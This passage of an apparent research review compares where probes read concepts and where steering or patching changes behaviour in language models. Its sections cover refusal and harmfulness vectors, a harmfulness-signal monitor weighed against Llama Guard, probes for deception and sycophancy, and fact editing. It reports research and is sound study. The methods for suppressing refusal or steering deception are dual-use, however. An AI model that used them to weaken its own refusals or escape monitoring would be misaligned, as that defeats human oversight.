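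To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request that asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Strengthening the model's representation of harm should therefore produce "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness vector to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector mostly left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness vector from harmful requests changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal vector did not.

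This is good evidence that the vectors do different things, but "No" is also a typical opening of a refusal, so the refusal vector may simply make negative replies more likely. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though nothing suggests that the model had come to see those requests as harmful. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the refusal vector mostly encodes surface signals, but it also shows that a vector can change the model's answer to a question about harm without changing its judgment of harm.

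A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts may detect either harmfulness or refusal. Qwen2 refuses 98% of the harmful requests in one standard set, so a probe that detected only refusal would seem to detect harmful requests almost perfectly. Which of the two it detects depends on the token it reads and on whether the training data include prompts where harmfulness and refusal differ. A probe on the last token of the request might be the most accurate for harmfulness, but a researcher who used its vector to steer refusal would probably be changing the wrong variable. Trying other layers would not fix this, because the harmfulness pattern at this token holds at nearly all of them.

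Which site is better depends on the purpose. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal on the request's last token, averaged over all layers. On Llama 2 it flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that the model had accepted, compared with 45.5% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier. On Qwen2 it flagged 54.6% of such requests, compared with 59.4% for Llama Guard 3. When they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its behaviour changed but its harmfulness and refusal signals barely did. This makes the harmfulness signal useful for monitoring, but it is further evidence that this signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. The refusal signal can't fully explain the model's behaviour after fine-tuning either.

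In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. They built 213 matched sets of prompts and measured activations at the final prompt token in versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.50, where their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Signals specific to one kind became prominent mainly in the upper layers.

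At the layer where the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were most alike, a probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was 95–96% accurate on knowledge refusals but only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. A probe can therefore be accurate on the kind of refusal it was trained on and still be a poor detector of refusal in general.

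### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so the last template token no longer comes right before the reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the decision to refuse still happens at the end of the prompt. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies for each chain, then scored how far each reply complied. In all four models, compliance varied much less among replies to the same chain than among replies to different chains, so at least part of the decision happens during the reasoning.

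For prompts where the chain of thought largely determined the outcome, the rest of the text was regenerated from successive points in the chain to find when the outcome became settled. In a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model, the outcome was often fixed after one sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

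The best layer for a refusal vector depended on which tokens the vector was computed from. It was between layers 15 and 17 for vectors from the tokens at the end of the prompt, and between layers 19 and 23 for vectors from the chain of thought. A layer sweep at a single token position can therefore miss the best site.

The shift to later layers needs some caution because the two sets differ in more than position. The first covers a few template tokens that are the same for every prompt, while the second averages over the whole chain of thought, which may contain hundreds of tokens with varied content. The models also have between 24 and 36 layers, so layer 16 is two thirds of the way through GPT-OSS-20B but less than half of the way through Qwen3-8B.

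Ablating the directions reduced refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%. A single layer and direction therefore captures refusal less cleanly in these models than the earlier results suggest.

### Separate tests for detection and steering

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used different tests to choose a site for reading and a site for steering. They studied three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, awareness that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

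For detection, they computed the mean difference at each of the 32 layers, averaged over the relevant tokens, and picked the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. For steering, they used a version of Marks and Tegmark's normalized indirect effect (NIE). The model read a transcript without the behaviour, followed by a question such as whether the assistant had been deceptive, and answered YES or NO. They added each layer's mean difference to the transcript tokens, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards YES. They chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total effect.

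| Behaviour | Detection layer (relative depth) | AUROC at that layer | Steering block (relative depth) | Middle of the block minus detection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (0.38) | 1.000 | 11–15 (0.34–0.47) | +1 |
| High stakes | 20 (0.63) | 0.949 | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) | −12 |
| Sycophancy | 19 (0.59) | 0.940 | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) | −11 |

The detection and steering sites coincide for deception, but for the other two behaviours the whole steering block lies nine or ten layers before the detection layer. The match for deception is partly due to a rule that breaks ties by choosing the earliest layer. AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and reached 1.000 at both layers 12 and 13. A slightly different dataset could have put the detection layer well after the steering block. In the same model, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe peaked four layers after the best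 layer for steering.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the detection layer is later for behaviours that are harder to recognise. Their deception examples differ only in whether the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive, whereas a sycophancy probe has to combine the assistant's reply with the truth of the user's claim. The model's size may matter too. They note that McKenzie and colleagues used the same training data to detect high stakes in a 70-billion-parameter model and chose a layer at a relative depth of 0.39, though with a different probe and with accuracy instead of AUROC.

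The steering test may favour early layers because it edits only the transcript tokens. The model gives its answer at the final token, using information from the transcript tokens. By the late layers, much of that information may already have moved, so an edit to the transcript comes too late. An edit that also covered later tokens might work best at a different block.

The sum of single-layer effects is also a poor guide to the effect of steering those layers together. Bajwa and Poesio chose a five-layer block for sycophancy because its single-layer effects, each measured at a strength of one class gap, had the highest sum. But adding the mean difference to all five layers at once, at the same strength, gave an NIE of −0.53 on held-out examples, which is the wrong direction. Five vectors of this size probably push the activations far beyond the range the model normally produces.

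The NIE measures how the model judges a transcript. Bajwa and Poesio also tested what the model writes by steering it while it generated replies, which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. For high stakes, steering with the mean difference at twice the class gap gave an NIE of 1.34 on conversations unlike the training data, but the behaviour score there rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On held-out examples that resembled the training data, the same edit raised the score from 4.08 to 7.54. For deception, the written replies barely changed on either test set.

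Sycophancy gave the opposite result. On arithmetic questions, steering with the mean difference at a strength of one class gap raised the sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.42, while the NIE was −0.92. The edit also damaged the text, with a coherence score of 4.17 compared with 9.21 at half the strength. One judge scored 24 replies per setting, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether its scores agreed with people's.

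These results limit what can be concluded from the gaps of 11 and 12 layers, which separate the layer where a probe detects a behaviour from the layers where an edit changes the model's judgment of a transcript. A search based on the model's replies could have chosen other layers, especially for sycophancy, where the two measures moved in opposite directions. A practitioner also can't tell from the gaps how much effect would be lost by steering at layer 19 or 20.

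## Evidence from swapping activations and editing weights

The optimised edits at random heads in Alpaca-7B showed that adding a vector can change a behaviour even at a site the model may not normally use for that behaviour. Activation patching and ablation instead change what a site already holds, so if the output changes, later layers use that content. Marks and Tegmark were led to the full stop after a statement by activation patching.

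A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that works, because the same information may still reach the output through another token or a later layer. Even a patch that works doesn't show which concept caused the effect, because a whole activation carries information about many things.

### Counting objects in images

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports that one small network had some sites where a probe was accurate but patching had no effect, and others where a probe was poor but patching changed the answer. The network was a vision transformer with 12 layers, fine-tuned to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and adds an extra token called CLS, which gathers information from the whole image and feeds the final classifier. The network counted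 perfectly on training and test images.

The patching experiments used pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. Huang and Chang copied one token's activation from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear probes at every layer to read the count from a single token.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Does patching change the predicted count? |
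|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Yes, if the patch adds or removes an object |
| Object | Middle | Rising, but below 90% | Yes, even if the object is in both images |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Yes |

Surprisingly, replacing the square's middle-layer activation in the one-object run with its activation from the two-object run raised the prediction from 1 to 2, even though the square is identical in both images. By the middle layers, the square's token therefore contained some information about the rest of the image.

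The rectangle's activation carried some information about the number of objects, but not the exact count. In one test, Huang and Chang patched this activation from an image with three objects into an image with the rectangle alone. The prediction rose from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) but never reached 3. With four objects, patching the rectangle and one square together gave 3 at layers 6 and 7, 2 at layer 8, and 1 from layer 9 onwards. The weak probe and the effective patch therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the probe had to name one of ten numbers, while the patch only had to raise the count. A probe trained to tell "more" from "fewer" might have done better.

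The probe may also understate what the middle layers contain, because it was trained on 750 of the 1,000 images and each activation has 768 numbers. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new images.

The lack of effect in the final layers is partly due to the architecture. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so an object token can influence the prediction only if a later attention layer copies its content to the CLS token. After the last layer, an object token can no longer affect the prediction, even if a probe there is accurate.

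The CLS result is more relevant to the choice of a layer. In the middle layers, a probe on CLS was more than 90% accurate, but replacing the entire CLS activation left the prediction unchanged. This swap also replaces the component along any direction a probe could find, so steering CLS there at an ordinary strength would probably fail too. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention is still writing the count from the object tokens into CLS at this stage, so later layers override the patch. They confirmed the patching pattern on 20 image pairs, but all the results come from one trained network and one artificial task.

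### The next word and the final answer

A probe can also be accurate because it detects something other than its intended target. Han, Kim and Jeon studied this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In their main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B solved synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Its reasoning often named a wrong candidate, and the researchers trained probes on the activation just before such a mention. At the last layer, the probe identified the candidate about to be named with an accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.234 for guessing. A probe trained on the same activations to identify the final answer reached only 0.221, compared with 0.186 for guessing.

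Results at other positions were similar. The probe's accuracy for the answer was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 0.857 one token before. A probe that seems to show that the model has already chosen its answer may therefore only detect the word the model is about to write.

Han and colleagues tested what the activations do by replacing the whole layer 20 activation just before the model named candidate B with one from another place in the same text. The table shows how often the model then named B and how often it named a different candidate, C′.

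| Replacement activation | Next mention is C′ | Next mention is still B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| From just before a mention of C′ | 0.700 | 0.277 |
| From a random position | 0.086 | 0.524 |
| From another mention of B | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| Noise of matching size | 0.003 | 0.990 |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the replacement activation was about to produce, not on the disturbance itself. The final answer changed in only about two of the 397 items with a swap (0.005) and about one without a swap (0.003).

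This experiment was exploratory, and Han and colleagues had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect, so it doesn't prove that the final answer is insensitive to the swap. They also point out that an activation just before a word must contain what later layers need to write that word, so the swap's success is almost expected. The swap may have had little effect on the answer because the model could still attend to the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning when it reached its conclusion.

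At layer 20, a probe identified the next mention with an accuracy of 0.906, and swapping activations changed that mention in most cases, so the next mention can be both read and changed there. Han and colleagues swapped activations at only one layer, so the result doesn't show that the best layers for reading a concept differ from the best layers for changing it. The swapped activations control the next mention but have little measurable influence on the final answer. A researcher who treated the probe as a detector of the final answer would have tried to change the answer in the wrong place.

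Which of the two targets is easier to read depends on the setting. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark with its reasoning mode on, probes at layer 22 beat their baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next option mentioned. This reverses the result of the puzzle experiment, but the model, task, positions and type of probe all differ between the two experiments, so the cause is unknown.

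Han and colleagues also tried steering at layer 20, pushing activations in the direction that most increased the probe's score for a chosen candidate. To check the method, they first steered at the position where the model writes its answer, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases. Because steering failed this check, they draw no conclusion from it, and the result is not evidence that swapping works where steering doesn't.

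### Removing the features a probe relies on

A probe's direction can combine parts of an activation that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated these parts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. At layer 20, an existing truth probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

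They split each activation with a sparse autoencoder into features, each a direction dᵢ (out of 16,384) with a strength fᵢ. They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment of the feature with the probe's weight vector w. The other used the gradient of the model's True–False margin with respect to fᵢ, which estimates how strongly a small change in the feature would change the answer. The two top-16 lists had only two features in common, and the top-200 lists had 22. To remove a set S of features, they replaced the activation h with

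h − Σ_{i∈S} fᵢdᵢ

and let the remaining layers run. The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score, taking feature strength into account | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
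| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Edit size doesn't explain the smaller number of flips, because the probe-aligned features made up more of the activation's length (13.9%) than the features high in both rankings (5.7%).

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use that direction at this layer. The feature set chosen using both the probe and feature strength did nearly as well. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that alignment with the probe's weights is, by itself, a poor guide to which features matter.

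The gap is smaller in a stricter test, where the features were chosen on half of the statements and removed on the other half. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random features. The share of flipped answers also varied with the number of features removed, rising to 31% with 96 shared features and falling to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

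The flips also went mostly from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in a test on 800 statements), and accuracy fell from 0.403 to 0.330. Removing the shared features therefore biased the model towards "False" rather than making it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues checked that it still answered with one of the two words, which is a weak test of side effects. They worked at one layer, next to the layer where earlier work had found that probe accuracy peaks, so the study compares features, not layers. It does show that two layers with equally accurate probes could differ in how much of the probe's direction the model uses.

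### A vision direction in text-only tasks

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on both images and text use vision-related directions when the input is only text. For Chameleon-7B, a Meta model with one shared vocabulary for images and words, they subtracted the average embedding of the image tokens from that of the text tokens. To compare layers, they ablated (removed) this direction from the activations one layer at a time while the model answered 250 questions per task.

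Removing the direction had the largest effect at layer 5, where it lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following movements described in words and raised it by 5.6 points on a task about evaluating logical expressions. Removing it at layer 20 changed accuracy on the movement task by only 0.8 points. In LLaMA-7B, which was trained only on text, removing the direction lowered accuracy on the movement task by 2.0 points.

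In this model, a probe restricted to the direction was most accurate at the layer where ablating that direction had the largest effect. But the comparison between layers has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues computed one direction from the embedding table and used it at every layer. By layer 20, activations varied less along it than along a random direction, so ablating it there removed almost nothing. The peak at layer 5 shows where this direction matters, but the model might use spatial information in another form at later layers.

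In the 30-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, a fixed direction taken from the embedding table had no selective effect at any combination of layers and strengths tested. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the direction at each layer from real images, removing it from the middle layers hurt the movement task 33.2 points more than the logic task. The earlier null result was therefore due to the fixed direction, not the layers.

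In BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images that both feed the same language layers, how well a direction could be read did not match the effect of removing it. For the understanding route, a probe restricted to the text-minus-image direction reached an accuracy of 0.73, well above random directions, but removing that direction did not hurt spatial tasks more than control tasks. Removing the corresponding direction for the generation route, at half strength in layers 21 to 27, hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than control tasks.

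Zhang and colleagues link the failure to an overlap in the late layers, where the understanding direction nearly coincides with the direction in which activations vary most (a cosine above 0.85). Removing the understanding direction therefore disrupts many things at once. But the generation direction does not affect only spatial tasks either. Removing it lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 53.6 points, so it is selective only relative to the chosen control tasks.

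### Editing a fact where the model stores it

The experiments so far tested whether an intervention agreed with a probe, but the results of two interventions can also conflict. The best-known case involves methods that edit a model's weights to change a single fact. These methods use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit, on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where it is stored.

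Causal tracing starts from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of the feed-forward blocks in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

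T = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

A T of 1 means that restoring those outputs brings the answer back completely.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether T predicts the success of an edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The experimenters edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by

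E = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. They then measured how much of the variance in E each factor explains.

| Predictor of edit success | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect T at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect T explains 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in edit success E. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between T and E was −0.13. A researcher who traced each fact and edited it where T was highest would thus have gained nothing over using one good layer for all facts.

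ROME may succeed too often to reveal a relationship between T and editing success. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably the gap between layer 28 and the other eight, which leaves little for T to explain. Experiments with other editing methods and goals partly address this problem. They included fine-tuning one or five layers, and editing to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these conditions the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving more for T to explain, yet T never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came from fine-tuning the model to give the true answer despite the noise, the condition most like tracing itself, and even there T added only about 3 points.

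Tracing did point to a useful token, the last one in the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it computes its edit from that token. The paper attributes tracing's failure to predict the best layers to edit to the way information about a fact builds up gradually through the network, so that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing finds where the information passes in the unedited model, which may not be where a change takes effect.

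### The same comparison in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing and editing in LLaDA and Dream, two of the diffusion models from the sentiment experiments above. They edited four layers at a time with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, and moved this window through the network. Besides causal tracing, they located facts by gradients and by setting the outputs of feed-forward blocks to zero. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the causal tracing curve across layers and each of the other curves.

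| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Zeroing feed-forward outputs | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, the three methods of locating a fact correlate almost perfectly with each other but only weakly with edit success, so an error in one method is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. The tracing effect falls after the early-to-middle layers, but edits keep working over a much wider range of layers.

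The practical difference between the two methods is smaller than the low correlation suggests. The best window for editing in both models was layers 4 to 7, in the early-to-middle region where tracing also peaks, and edits there succeeded for 97% of facts in Dream. As with the flat probe curves, many layers do almost equally well, so their ranking is a poor guide to how much editing success a researcher would lose by using tracing to choose layers.

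LLaDA's correlation of 0.98 doesn't overturn the GPT-J result either. Park and Jo compared curves averaged over many facts, using one set of facts for tracing and another for editing, whereas the GPT-J experiment tested whether tracing a fact helps to edit that same fact. Both results can hold if facts share a common curve and their individual departures from it are mostly noise. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so each curve has fewer independent points than windows.

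Choosing the wrong token can reduce editing success more. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model, tracing had its strongest effect at the first token of the subject's name, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there, compared with 91% at the last token of the name.

An edit at a good site can still fail because of how it was computed. In LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. MEMIT had optimised the edit for a fully masked answer, but LLaDA fills in an answer step by step, so its input also includes partly completed answers. When Park and Jo included these in the optimisation, while still editing layers 4 to 7, success on four-token answers rose to 73%. The original edits alone would have made those layers look like a poor place to store longer answers.

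## Why the best layers can differ

When a transformer layer computes whether a statement is true, it adds the result to the residual stream, which carries it to every later layer. A probe can read the result at any of those layers. An edit changes the model's behaviour only if a later component, such as an attention head, a feed-forward block or the final output matrix, uses the result. At deeper layers, fewer of these components remain, so steering loses its effect while the probe stays accurate.

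*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that a network represents and information that its later computations use. It compares this to human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

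### A sum that a network encodes and never uses

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network that adds three whole numbers i, j and k. It has three hidden units:

a = i + j, b = i + j + k, d = k

output = 0·a + 1·b + 0·d

For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on unit a recovers i + j perfectly for every input. But setting a to 100 leaves the output at 9, because the output weight on a is zero. The network computes the whole sum in one step, in unit b, though someone who saw only the probe result might conclude that it adds i and j first and then adds k.

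The example is artificial, but Geiger and colleagues found something similar in BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate (for instance, that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread"). They looked for sites in the model that hold the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. Probes found it at nearly every site they tried, even after a correction for what the same kind of probe can learn from random labels. They then copied the activation at each site from one sentence pair into another, and checked whether the model's answer became the one that logic gives for the swapped phrases. This worked at only a few sites. The best was in the fourth layer, and even there the swap worked consistently for only part of the 1,000 examples. Some of the difference between the probe and swap results arises because the swap had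 to produce one particular answer, which is a stricter test than the probe faced.

### A linear example

A model with a few weights shows how the two curves come apart. Suppose the model has seven layers, and layer 4 writes a concept c into one direction of the stream, with c = 1 for a true statement and c = −1 for a false one. Let s_l be the component of the stream along that direction after layer l. It is 0 up to layer 3 and equals c from layer 4 onwards. Layers 5, 6 and 7 read this component with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and pass what they read to the output in other directions. The output matrix also reads it directly, with weight 0.1. The score for the behaviour is

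y = 0.5·s₄ + 0.3·s₅ + 0.1·s₆ + 0.1·s₇

Steering after layer l adds 1 to s_l and to every later s, so the effect on y is the sum of the weights of the readers after layer l. Ablation after layer l removes the stream's component along the direction at that point, but not what later layers add along it.

| Where the edit happens | Probe | Effect of adding the direction | Share of the concept's influence that ablation removes |
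|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | Chance | 1.0 | 0 |
| After layer 4 | Perfect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After layer 5 | Perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 6 | Perfect | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After layer 7 | Perfect | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probe works equally well in the last four rows, so sampling noise determines which one looks best. If each is equally likely to be chosen, the average steering effect is 0.45, which is 55% less than at the best layer. The loss can be larger if the concept becomes easier to read with depth. For example, if layer 6 added a little more evidence about c, the probe would peak after layer 6, where steering has only a fifth of its full effect.

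Adding the direction before layer 4 works as well as adding it right after, because the vector stays in the residual stream for later layers to read. Ablating the direction before layer 4 does nothing, because layer 4 writes the concept afterwards. The best layers for steering and ablation can therefore differ within the same model, and successful steering at an early layer doesn't show that the model has computed the concept by then.

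The researcher also needs to know which direction to use. The mean difference at layer 3 would be pure noise in this model, so a researcher who computed the vector afresh at each layer would find no effect there, while one who reused the layer 4 vector would find the full effect. Reusing a direction from another layer does work in practice. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B with directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50, but applied them at layer 33 because the results there were better.

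*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found a pattern similar to the lower rows of the table. Late layers arranged numbers by size in an orderly way, but changing the information about size affected the model's comparisons only in early layers. The early effect was small, 2.8 percentage points on a baseline of 78.6%. The edits moved activations along a single straight direction, so late layers might still use number size in a form that these edits don't change.

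### When the emotion word appears

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in Qwen2.5-Omni. They argue that steering works in layers where the representation of an emotion is stable but the model's choice of word is not yet fixed. To find where the choice becomes fixed, they applied the logit lens to 90 runs, covering 30 prompts and three emotions, and recorded the layer at which the word for the target emotion first entered the top 50 candidates.

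The median layer for word commitment was 23, where the word jumped to first or second place after typically ranking around ten-thousandth in earlier layers. Steering peaked before that, at layer 19, and the probe reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20. This order would explain why steering at layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, had no measurable effect.

They had written down three hypotheses in advance, and two held. But two of the three were opposites (commitment comes before saturation, and saturation comes before commitment), so one of those two was almost bound to hold. The third was that the steering peak lies within four layers of commitment. The measured distance was exactly four, and the hypothesis would have failed if they had used the steering peak for joy, layer 18.

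The timing is also only indirect evidence. It comes from one model and from prompts that already carried an emotion, whereas the steering experiments started from neutral prompts. The logit lens applies the final output matrix to activations that later layers have yet to transform, so the activations could represent the upcoming emotion word well before layer 23 in a form that the matrix doesn't pick up. Even when one word already leads the prediction, adding a vector that points towards a different word can still change it at the last layer, because the final matrix reads whatever is in the stream.

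### The two-factor formula

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a formula that multiplies how well the probe reads the concept by how many layers remain:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here L_max is the number of the last layer. Steering should have no effect where accuracy is below θ or where fewer than τ layers remain. θ and τ were tuned separately for each model.

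| Model | θ | τ | Predicted steering peak | Measured steering peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The formula uses two adjustable numbers per model to match one layer per model, which is a weak test, and the fitted values look questionable. In Qwen, the probe's best accuracy is about 0.56, barely above θ = 0.54. The probe first reaches 95% of its peak, about 0.53, at layer 20, so the formula seems to predict no steering effect at any earlier layer. But the largest single-layer effect in the sweep, for joy, was at layer 18. In Phi-4, τ = 14 makes the predicted effect zero from layer 17 onwards, so the predicted peak is the last layer with a nonzero predicted effect.

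The formula's nine-layer miss in MiniCPM follows from its shape. After the probe-best layer, probe accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the formula can never predict a steering peak after the probe peak, whatever θ and τ are. Wang and colleagues propose a third factor, a minimum depth for steering to work, but don't define it. MiniCPM is a poor model for finding such a factor because steering it towards joy had no measurable effect.

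### Late steering of sentiment

The formula's limitation matters more for the text models. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering sentiment worked best after the probe peak in all three cases, and at the deepest layer of the sweep in two of them. The linear example can't produce this pattern either. Moving a fixed vector to a deeper layer can only reduce the number of later components that read it, so its effect stays level or falls with depth.

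The outcome they measured is part of the reason. The sentiment score depends only on the next word, so the direct path to the output probably carries much more weight than it does for truthfulness. Suppose the weights in the example were 0.1 for each of the three readers and 0.7 for the direct path. Steering after layers 4 to 7 would have effects of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The effect no longer collapses in the late layers, but it still doesn't rise.

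For the effect of an edit to rise with depth, something else has to change too. The added vector's length was a fixed fraction of the activation's length, so if activations grow longer with depth, the vector does too, and its effect on the output may grow as well. The vector's direction may also matter, since it was computed separately at each layer. The mean difference between positive and negative reviews may point more directly at words like "great" and "terrible" in later layers than in earlier ones. Later layers may also partly cancel an edit, which would weaken edits at early layers most.

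### Edits that fade

*Stories in Space* is the clearest report of such cancelling in a text model. A shift made with probe weights at one layer faded before the output, which the paper attributes to self-repair by the model. But steering with the mean difference worked at a single layer, which suggests that the probe vector rather than the layer caused the failure.

If the effect of a steering edit fades on later probes, that doesn't necessarily mean the model is correcting it. Each probe measures activations along its own direction, so an unchanged steering vector could register less on later probes as the model's way of encoding the concept changes. To distinguish these explanations, one could subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one at each later layer and measure the component of the difference along the original steering vector. That component should shrink if later layers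 are cancelling the edit.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, using probes that estimate how far the denoising process has advanced. Pushing this estimate away from its true value at layer 6 had almost no effect on the probes' readings by the final blocks, except when the push was towards an extreme value. The paper offers this as the reason steering at early layers had failed.

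A small change to the linear example shows how fading changes the steering curve. Suppose every layer, after reading the stream, cancels half of whatever a researcher has added. The table gives the effect of adding the direction, first with the original weights and then with the weights that favour the direct path.

| Where the edit happens | Original weights, no fading | Original weights, half fades per layer | Direct path 0.7, no fading | Direct path 0.7, half fades per layer |
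|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| After layer 4 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| After layer 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| After layer 6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| After layer 7 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With fading, the original weights give a curve that peaks in the middle of the network, like the truthfulness curves, and the direct-path weights give one that rises to the last layer, like the sentiment curves in Qwen and LLaMA. The same mechanism could therefore produce both shapes, depending only on which readers affect the outcome. This is only a possibility, because the half-cancelling rule was made up for the example.

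*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a case that the simple version of this account doesn't explain. It studied how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise, which the model has to infer from the partner's messages. A probe read the expertise best at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect. Injecting the same activation difference past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the signal, and the effect began near layer 36. A control showed no such delay. The paper's explanation is that the later stages of the network, which set the output, don't use the inferred attribute until around that layer.

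However, the fact that a later layer reads the concept doesn't fully explain why the edit at layer 8 failed. If the residual stream had preserved the injected difference, it would still have been there at layer 36. Either the edit must have faded, or the later layers must have taken the information from other tokens or in another form. The small corpus also makes the estimate at each layer rough. The experimenters predict that the delay will be longer for attributes a model must infer than for those stated outright, which other groups can test.

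### Resistance across tokens

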